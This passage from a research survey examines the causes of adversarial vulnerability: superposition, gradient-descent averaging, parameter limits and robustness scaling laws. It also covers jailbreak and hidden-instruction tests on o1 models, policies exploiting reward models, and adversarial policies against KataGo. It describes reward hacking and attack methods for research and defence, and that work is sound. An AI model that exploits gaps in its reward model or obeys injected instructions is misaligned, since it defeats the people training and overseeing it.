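Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, developing a hypothesis that Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Rarer features interfere less often, so making features rarer leads a network to store more of them. Across 30 networks, attacks could do more damage to those with more superposition.

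This trend dipped once, where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. A possible reason is that opposite features have a negative overlap, so activating one can mask the other but can't make it seem present. If so, how features overlap matters as well as how many there are. A reward direction that had only negative overlaps with irrelevant features would be safe from the attack described above, since those features could only lower the score.

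Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training did reduce it in the small networks, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones. They couldn't control superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild an internal vector from a few active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the vectors of the more robust classifiers more accurately, which suggests less superposition. An attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as the original images did.

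These results don't show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust. Adversarial training could separately reduce superposition and increase robustness, for example by making the network drop non-robust features, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reports.

A further difficulty is that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured superposition as the number of "effective features" in a layer divided by the number of neurons. The number of effective features is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the features' shares of the total activation. Ten equally active features count as 10, while rarely active ones add little.

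Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features on tasks with two classes, but often reduced it on tasks with ten classes, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features, while deep layers gained up to four times as many.

This is good evidence against the simple rule that more superposition means less robustness. But the measure counts features and doesn't account for how their directions overlap, so a network could store more features and still be more robust if they are arranged more safely. Bereska and colleagues leave open whether superposition affects robustness.

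### Why gradient descent can miss a robust network

A network may not keep every feature separate even when it has room to. Two papers from 2022 and 2023 proved this for networks with two layers of weights and ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Both study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) considers $m$ training examples, each a vector of $d$ values with length $\sqrt{d}$, that are nearly at right angles to one another. A network that gives each example its own neuron can be robust, since changing its answer takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$, comparable to the distance between examples. However, once gradient flow has fitted the training data, it converges to a network that a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ can fool,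 if each class has a sizeable share of the examples. The same perturbation works on every training example when it is added for one class and subtracted for the other.

The theorem covers only training examples, and there must be fewer of them than the input dimension $d$. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data in $k$ clusters. Gradient flow finds a network that classifies almost all new examples correctly, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ makes it misclassify them. Again, a much more robust network exists. The result holds for networks of any width, but the clusters must be nearly at right angles to each other, and there can be at most about a tenth as many clusters as dimensions.

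A simplified case shows the reason. Suppose there are 100 cluster centres of length 1, all at right angles to each other, with 50 in each of two classes. Centres from different classes are 1.41 apart, so no classifier can withstand changes of more than half that distance, 0.71, at every centre.

A network can come close to this limit with one neuron per cluster and a threshold that keeps each neuron inactive for all other clusters. A network with just two neurons, one that adds up the 50 directions of the first class and one that adds up the other 50, can also classify every centre correctly, but it responds to all 100 directions at once. An attacker can move an input by 0.01 along each direction, toward the wrong class. These moves cancel the network's output, although their combined length is only $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$.

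Gradient flow favours the second kind of network because it needs smaller weights. After the network has fitted every training example, further training drives it towards a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the size of the weights while keeping a fixed margin on every example. In the case above, half the sum of the squared weights is about 14 for the two-neuron network and about 224 for a network with 100 thresholded neurons. Small weights usually help a network generalise, and they do here too. The network loses robustness because the margin can be large relative to the weights even when the inputs are close to the decision boundary.

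A shortage of dimensions or neurons can't be the cause. There are more dimensions than clusters, and the network can have any number of neurons, so it doesn't have to combine the directions. The arithmetic still resembles interference, since many small contributions add up to a large one.

Later work on the same kind of data suggests that more detailed training labels can help. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that the neurons do converge to averages of the cluster centres when training starts from small weights. They also prove that a two-layer network reaches the best possible order of robustness if its training labels name the cluster instead of just the class. Finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

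Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, change the neuron instead of the labels. Their neuron responds much more weakly to inputs whose direction differs from its own, which encourages each neuron to specialise in one cluster. They prove that the specialised classifier withstands changes of up to nearly 0.71 in the units above, while the averaging one fails at about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Their claim that training finds the specialised classifier is partly a conjecture, which their experiments support.

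All four papers prove their results for two-layer networks, but reward models are deep transformers, so the results may not carry over. The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues also apply only after a network has fitted every training label, and developers don't necessarily train a reward model that far. The training losses are similar, however, because the Bradley-Terry loss is the logistic loss applied to a difference in scores.

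The result on finer labels nevertheless suggests testing reward models trained on separate labels for accuracy, clarity and tone. A single preference between two answers resembles a class label, because it doesn't record which of these qualities made one answer better. Separate labels might make a reward model less likely to average the qualities into one easily exploited direction.

### How many parameters a smooth fit requires

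A robust network must also be possible at the chosen size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on the steepness of a network that fits noisy data. Steepness here means the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input, anywhere in the input space. For $n$ training examples with $d$ values each and a network with $p$ parameters, the limit is of order

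$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The network needs about $n$ parameters to fit the examples at all but about $nd$ to fit them smoothly.

The theorem has three main conditions. The network's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, and the parameter values can't be enormous. The inputs must come from a distribution with strong concentration of measure, or from a mixture of such distributions. The labels must contain noise that the network partly fits, meaning that its average squared error on the training data is below the noise level.

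Random labels of +1 and −1 make the proof easiest to follow.

1. Fix one function with steepness $L$. Because of concentration, the inputs where it outputs +1 and the inputs where it outputs −1 can't both be common. One of the two sets has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. The chance that this function fits all $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors.
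4. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which means that $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The formula gives a steepness of about 3.9 for a network with 10 million parameters and 1 for a network with 154 million. These figures are only rough guides to scale, because the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and assumes inputs with typical distances of about 1.

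The right value of $d$ is also uncertain. If the images effectively varied in only 30 directions, $nd$ would be 1.5 million, and 10 million parameters would be more than enough. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using an effective dimension of this kind. They estimate that robust networks for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this estimate highly speculative. The networks people were then training to be robust on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion.

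A smooth fit under these conditions requires $nd$ parameters, but having that many doesn't guarantee one. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function with about $nd$ parameters, but ordinary training may find a different function. The theorem of Frei and colleagues describes this failure of training in networks of any size.

A network that breaks the limit isn't necessarily fragile on typical inputs either, because the law only guarantees a steep slope somewhere, possibly far from any ordinary input. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data and still have an extremely small average squared slope. The law therefore supports neither the nearness claim nor the top-score claim.

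A network can also escape the law by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training when the error reaches the noise level. This agrees with Nakkiran's experiment on black and white pictures, where fitting mislabeled examples made the network fragile. For reward models, the law's most practical lesson may be to avoid fitting every disputed comparison.

The formula is hard to apply to text. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters and a million training answers, it gives about 0.7 if $d$ is the 4,096 dimensions of the final internal vector, which is no obstacle to robustness. It gives about 14 if $d$ counts 4,096 numbers for each of 400 tokens. Nobody has established which count is right, or that either representation of text has the required concentration.

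Later versions relax some of the conditions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a limit of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any bounded data, but this is only 0.07 in the CIFAR-10 example. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension to common classification losses.

### Comparing the explanations

The explanations differ in what would count as a cure, and in whether they make vulnerability a necessity or a product of design.

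| Explanation | What would count as a cure | Necessity or design |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of measure | Eliminating errors, or data that aren't concentrated | Necessary for any classifier with errors, if the data are concentrated |
| Non-robust features | Different data, or training against the relevant changes | Design |
| Superposition | More dimensions, fewer features or a safer arrangement | Overlap is necessary when features outnumber dimensions; exploitable errors may not be |
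| Averaging by gradient descent | Finer labels, different neurons or a different training method | Design |
| Too few parameters | More parameters, or not fitting the noise | Steepness is necessary in small networks that fit noise |

Several of these causes can operate together, and fixing one may not fix the others. A wider network would have more parameters and more room for its features, but gradient descent could still average them. Finer labels could prevent the averaging but also give the network more features to store, which might increase superposition.

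Attacks transfer between networks, but three of the explanations predict this, so it doesn't settle which is right. Networks trained on similar data may learn the same non-robust features or arrange their features in the same way. In the theorem of Frei and colleagues, one perturbation fools every network that gradient flow could converge to. Even the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues can be interpreted in more than one way. Gorton and Lewis suggest that its tiny changes taught the new network about real deer by activating interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

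In a controlled experiment, Stevinson and colleagues gave each class its own dimension and attacks failed, so superposition was the cause of the fragility in that task. Frei and colleagues prove that networks can also be fragile when they have ample room to represent features separately. Each mechanism is therefore enough to cause fragility in its own setting, but neither is necessary in general.

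Superposition provides the strongest case that adversarial inputs are unavoidable, because people care about a very large number of things in an answer and any network has a finite number of dimensions. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, making a network more robust must reduce its capacity. But a reward model computes only one number from its final vector, so it doesn't have to recover every feature separately. It could tolerate a lot of overlap between features, as long as irrelevant ones couldn't add up to a high score.

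To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could train several reward models on the same answers, varying the width of the final vector, the detail of the labels and how closely the model fits disputed comparisons, and then run the gibberish search on each. If gibberish stopped outscoring real answers mainly in the wider models, superposition would be the most likely cause. A larger effect from finer labels would suggest averaging, and a larger effect from looser fitting would suggest noise in the preferences.

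## Scaling laws for robustness in image and language models

If fragility comes from a shortage of parameters, dimensions or informative data, larger networks and better data should reduce it, and enough scale might make networks as robust as humans. Whether it does depends on what researchers measure: accuracy on unusual but unaltered pictures, resistance to adversarial search in networks with no special training, or resistance to adversarial search after adversarial training.

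### Unusual pictures and deliberate searches

Scale has helped a lot with unusual pictures. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that researchers selected because an ordinary classifier misclassified them. OpenAI's CLIP, trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, did far better on it than networks trained only on ImageNet. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that a version of OpenAI's o1 also generally did better on these photographs when it reasoned for longer.

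More data doesn't guarantee even this milder kind of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested image classifiers on images with randomly changed hue, saturation, contrast and brightness. The average failure rate was 7.4% for a network trained on ImageNet-1k's 1.3 million images, 6.5% for one trained on 2 billion images, and 10.4% for one trained on another huge web collection. These networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

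Ordinary training gives almost no protection against a search for adversarial inputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, includes an ordinarily trained network that correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks, when the attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy.

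After adversarial training, the best network on the leaderboard still classifies 73.71% of the test pictures correctly under attack. The nearness claim therefore describes ordinary CIFAR-10 networks well at this distance, but adversarial training can make it false. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial neighbour exists, but the leaderboard also includes a small network with a mathematical guarantee that none exists for 32.24% of the test pictures. The nearness claim is provably false for that network at this distance, although the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

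### A scaling law for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much more robust adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could make networks as scale increased. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make the rest.

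They also varied the quality of the generated pictures, using seven generator settings with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 35.5 down to 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 for a perfect match. Before the network learned from a picture, an attack altered the picture in ten small steps, so each round of training took about nine times as much computation as usual.

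Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures and $f$ their FID. The main fitted law is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+f)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+f)^{0.16},$$

where the loss $L$ combines errors on unaltered and attacked test pictures. The first term comes from the network's limited size and the second from the limited number of pictures. Multiplying either quantity by ten shrinks its term by a little over 40%. The third term remains however large the network and the dataset become, and only better pictures reduce it.

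Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss to accuracy with a straight line, $1.2575 - 0.7496L$. Together, the two formulas give these predictions:

| Parameters | Training pictures | FID | Predicted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 71% |
| 3.16 billion | 100 million | 1.65 | 73% |
| 3.16 billion | 1 billion | 1.65 | 76% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 84% |
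| 316 million | 100 million | 0 | 74% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 90% |

The law implied that the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more pictures did about 1 percentage point better. A larger run, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training examples, set the record of 73.71%. This network gets 93.68% of unaltered pictures right.

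Going much further by scale alone looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with perfect training pictures, reaching the human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 700 million times the compute of the record run. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. According to the scaling law, the best use of that compute would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion pictures.

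The ceiling near 90% is less certain than the slow progress towards it. This law is a curve fitted to networks with accuracies far below 90%, unlike the parameter-count law of the previous section, which is a theorem. The formula's constant third term also builds in a ceiling. A second formula, fitted to a wider range of image quality, puts the ceiling at about 87%.

A third approach used a simple power law with no separate constant for the ceiling. With one of the better generators and $10^{25}$ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, while the main formula predicts 0.61. On the straight-line conversion, these losses correspond to accuracies of 88% and 80%. All the predictions assume the same training method, and a better method could follow a different law.

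### What people see in the attacked pictures

To find out why the predicted ceiling was below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the altered versions of these pictures.

The people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they got all the other 7,371 pictures right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The same people did much better on the unaltered versions, so the pictures weren't simply hard to begin with. In some cases the attack had changed what the picture showed.

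Bartoldson and colleagues classed a picture as invalid unless at least two of the four participants, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the test set. (The often-quoted figure of roughly 10% is the average human error rate.) For 39% of these invalid pictures, most participants made the same "mistake" as the network, such as seeing a dog in what had been a picture of a horse. The rest no longer showed any object clearly.

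This undermines the usual idea of what solving the problem would mean. The benchmark uses the corrupted-instance definition from the first section, which compares the network's answer with the original picture's label. If an altered picture of a horse now looks like a dog, the network gets credit only for answering "horse", although "dog" would be correct under the error-region definition. A network with a perfect score would therefore have to disagree with people about what some pictures show.

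Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid pictures are part of why people don't reach 100% on this benchmark, but not why the network does worse than people.

The human figure also comes from an easier test. The attack aimed to fool the network, and nobody searched for changes that would fool these particular people. GPT-4 shows how much this could matter. By the same calculation its accuracy is 85.31%, almost 12 points above the record network's, but Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it more robust, because nobody attacked GPT-4 either. A network that scored 90% against attacks designed for it would have passed a harder test than the people did. (Adversarial examples designed for people are the subject of a later section.)

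"Human-like robustness" can mean matching people's answers on a fixed set of attacked pictures, or being as hard to fool as a person when each is attacked directly. The study measures only the first, with three raters, all from the research team. The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human score is suggestive but could be a coincidence. Attacking a different network would produce different pictures, and the share of invalid ones could change.

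Attacks can also produce invalid pictures during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which a training attack altered a picture of a horse until it could pass for a dog, but the label remained "horse". Training on such pictures teaches the network a wrong answer. Removing them might improve robustness, though nobody has shown by how much.

### The record in 2026 and its cost

As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was still 73.71%. MeanSparse, a modified version of the record network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under attacks adapted to the modification. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the 75.28% figure. The 2-point gap between the two tests is a small example of how a defence can look better than it is when testers use only standard attacks.

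The leaderboard record was about 44% in 2018, 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023. This slowdown fits the scaling law but doesn't independently confirm a ceiling. The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so part of the standstill may be due to fewer researchers submitting new ones.

Scale still improves robustness on larger images. Zaremba and colleagues cite a network with about 1 billion parameters, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples, that reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet. This was more than 10 percentage points above earlier work, though the attacker could change each pixel value by only 4/255.

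Robust networks also tend to do worse on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinary networks. The ten most robust networks for CIFAR-10 were on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary network. The gap was 13.1 points on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs of 100 kinds of object.

Part of the gap reflects differences in design. Across all the robust CIFAR-100 networks, the average gap to the best ordinary network was 29.5 points. For the ten networks that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of the same design, the average gap was 14.0 points. That is still substantial, and developers of reward models might face a similar tradeoff between judging ordinary answers well and withstanding a search for adversarial inputs.

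### Model size and the cost of attack

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studies a different kind of attack, in which the attacker adds a short string to a text given to a language model. The string leaves the correct answer unchanged but may change the model's. The experiments covered ten sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, up to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models up to 14 billion. Most of the models were classifiers, with tasks such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review was positive.

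Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size seemed to make no difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words.

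In two tasks that resemble the work of a reward model, Howe and colleagues trained models to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations from a human preference dataset. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on the harmlessness task, but there was no obvious benefit on the helpfulness task. These models compare two conversations directly instead of scoring each one, and an attack succeeds if it reverses a correct choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether larger models are less likely to give a bad answer a top score.

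Adversarial training improved robustness much more than size alone. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute. They were also more robust when the attacker put the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end. No model was reliably robust when the string came at the start.

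Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender used more compute for adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a successful attack grows as the square root of the defender's compute. If the defender uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker then needs only 10 times as much. If both sides use 100 times as much, the attacker gains an advantage.

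The trend across model sizes was more favourable to the defender. When models were given the same amount of compute for adversarial training, larger ones took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues, but this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

This comparison matters for reward models because training the policy is the attack, so the developer supplies the compute for both the attack and the defense. If reward models behaved like the spam classifiers, increasing the compute for policy training and for the reward model's adversarial training in equal proportion would make exploitation more common, unless the reward model also grew. Nobody has measured these compute requirements for reward models.

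*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a more recent study, reached a similar conclusion about size after attacking Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more compute to attack, but their robustness did not necessarily improve to match.

### More time to reason

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether models become more robust when they reason for longer before answering. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024, and did not train either model against the attacks in the study.

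In one group of tests, the attacker controlled part of a prompt containing a mathematics problem and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. More effort by the attacker raised the success rate, but for any fixed level of effort, the rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate to zero in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions.

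Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the improvement wasn't steady. Zaremba and colleagues say that these models can still be broken.

Longer reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker trying to obtain information relevant to a harmful request could reword the request freely, and it often found a version that the model could answer without clearly breaking a rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's rules and the test's scoring rather than to a failure of robustness. They compare the model to a judge who applies the law better with more time to think but can't fix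 its loopholes.

The comparison is discouraging for reward models because nobody has fully written down which answers people value. A policy can exploit gaps in the instructions as well as mistakes in applying them. The reasoning judges described earlier are consistent with this concern, since they gave high marks to refusals of harmless requests.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but that it consistently makes them less robust when attackers have access to the reasoning. A policy that receives only a judge's score has no access to the judge's reasoning, but a developer who also gives it the judge's written reasons might create the same problem.

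*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that longer reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data. Models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training, would then gain most. The paper's experiments, which included image attacks with full access to the model, fit this proposal. If it is right, reasoning adds to adversarial training but can't replace it.

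A limited literature search in October 2026 found no comparable measurements for the leading models of 2026. The o1 results are two years old, and current models might do considerably better.

### Evidence from reward models

The CIFAR-10 law concerns image classifiers, and most of the results on reasoning concern chat models. Direct tests of how size affects reward models are rarer, and they give little reason to expect that scaling alone will make these models robust. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted an unrelated sentence succeeded more often as size increased. This agrees with the *HARVE* results described earlier.

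The developers of these same models trained them on 26 million preference pairs, according to Tamber and colleagues, hundreds of times as many as in the datasets for some of the retraining experiments described earlier. The largest model still failed in the gibberish study. But these models apparently had no adversarial training, so they resemble the ordinary CIFAR-10 network more than the record one.

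Nobody seems to have fitted a scaling law for adversarially trained reward models. To do so, researchers could vary a reward model's size, the number of comparisons it is trained on and the share of doubtful labels, retrain each version on its own adversarial inputs, and then search for new ones. They could then plot the share of prompts for which this second search finds a bad answer that outscores the best known good one.

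## A superhuman Go program with exploitable play

Evidence about reward models is hard to interpret because someone has to decide which high-scoring answers are bad. Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, mostly avoids this problem because the rules determine who has won. KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any person, uses a value model to estimate its chance of winning from a given position. If the model puts that chance at 99% in positions from which KataGo keeps losing, the model is wrong.

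### How KataGo chooses a move

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a neural network with two main outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. KataGo uses both to search a tree of possible continuations. Each step of the search, called a visit, starts from the current position, follows moves down the tree and adds one new position. At each branching point it follows the move $m$ with the highest

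$$Q_m + 1.1\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_m}.$$

Here $Q_m$ is the mean forecast over all positions explored after $m$, and $p_m$ is the policy head's probability for $m$. The number of times the search has tried $m$ is $n_m$, and $n$ is the total for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy head gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

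Search can correct the value head's mistakes because later positions are often easier to judge. But if the network misjudges a family of positions in the same way, averaging their values preserves the error until the search reaches positions where the loss is obvious.

KataGo learns by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The value head learns to predict who won these games, and the policy head learns to imitate the search. Because both players have the same blind spots, if neither can attack a certain kind of group well, the group tends to survive, and the training data make it look safe.

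### Why Go seemed the most favourable case

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave some of the following reasons for expecting Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so withstanding an opponent is the whole task. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and even in practice, self-play should find the easy exploits and train them away. An attacker can also make only legal moves, and search would play perfectly with unlimited computation.

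KataGo is undoubtedly strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game. Shin had said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

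Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. It started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict replies, but could not see the network's weights. The researchers gradually strengthened its opponent, first by using later versions of KataGo and then by giving KataGo more search.

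The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the score favoured the attacker. Training this attacker took only 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, but it worked only against versions with little or no search, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using 2,223 GPU-days. They estimated that this was 14% of KataGo's training compute, while a later estimate put it at 10%.

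The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker's win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more, to 82% at a million visits and 72% at 10 million, with 50 games at each of these settings. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker beat KataGo by exploiting one pattern, though even amateurs could beat the attacker. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, illustrates the pattern. The attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the attacker surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring.

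KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of such a game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. By then the position could have been lost for many moves. No position can score above 100%, so this is almost a literal example of the top-score claim.

The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them. Unlike high-scoring gibberish, this exploit is an idea that people can understand and reuse. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, with no computer assistance. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since beaten several more programs in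 the same way.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had introduced the first in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions taken from the attack.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained on both self-play and games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.

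The third defence was a new program that Tseng and colleagues trained with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information mainly from neighbouring points, so KataGo might have learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local test that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The compute column includes the compute used to train any earlier attackers that the new ones started from.

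| Defence | New attack | Attacker's compute, as a share of the program's | Attacker's win rate | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits | – |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the ninth round | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% |
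| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 5% | 81% at 512 visits | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | – | 78% |

Each defence worked against attacks that the program had trained on. After the developer added positions from the first two attacks in the table, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. But adapting an older attacker to the May 2024 network took only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of that network's training compute. The new rings had a different size and shape, which makes almost no difference to a person defending against them. This is evidence that a network can learn to handle many examples of a flaw without learning to handle the flaw in general, and it is stronger than the evidence from the retraining studies on reward models.

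In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The trap takes a small, fixed number of moves, so a deeper search usually finds it. In the ring attacks, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, which may be why these attacks still work against much more search.

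The nine rounds did make the program harder to exploit when it searched deeply. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games, and its training had stalled. The attacker from the ninth round won 59% at the same setting, so the program would have looked nearly robust there if Tseng and colleagues had tested only the separately trained attacker. Training the attackers in the nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defences. The defended program also became somewhat weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the original.

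Adapting the old attacker to the vision transformer took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. That percentage is misleadingly high because the transformer had little training. The result still shows that this flaw is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues also built an 11 by 11 position that Black was winning, but the transformer program with 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, Black was still winning, and the program's estimate for White fell to 1.7%. The program therefore misjudged a position one stone away from one it judged correctly. With 2,048 visits, its estimate for White in the original position fell to 6.5%.

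The transformer program became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original attacker as it trained. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because training against an opponent with the same weaknesses does little to reward exploring unusual strategies, but they did not test this directly.

### Results since then

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may make a Go program harder to exploit. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that this design reduced the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. The 24% is for an existing attacker, so one trained against the new network could succeed more often.

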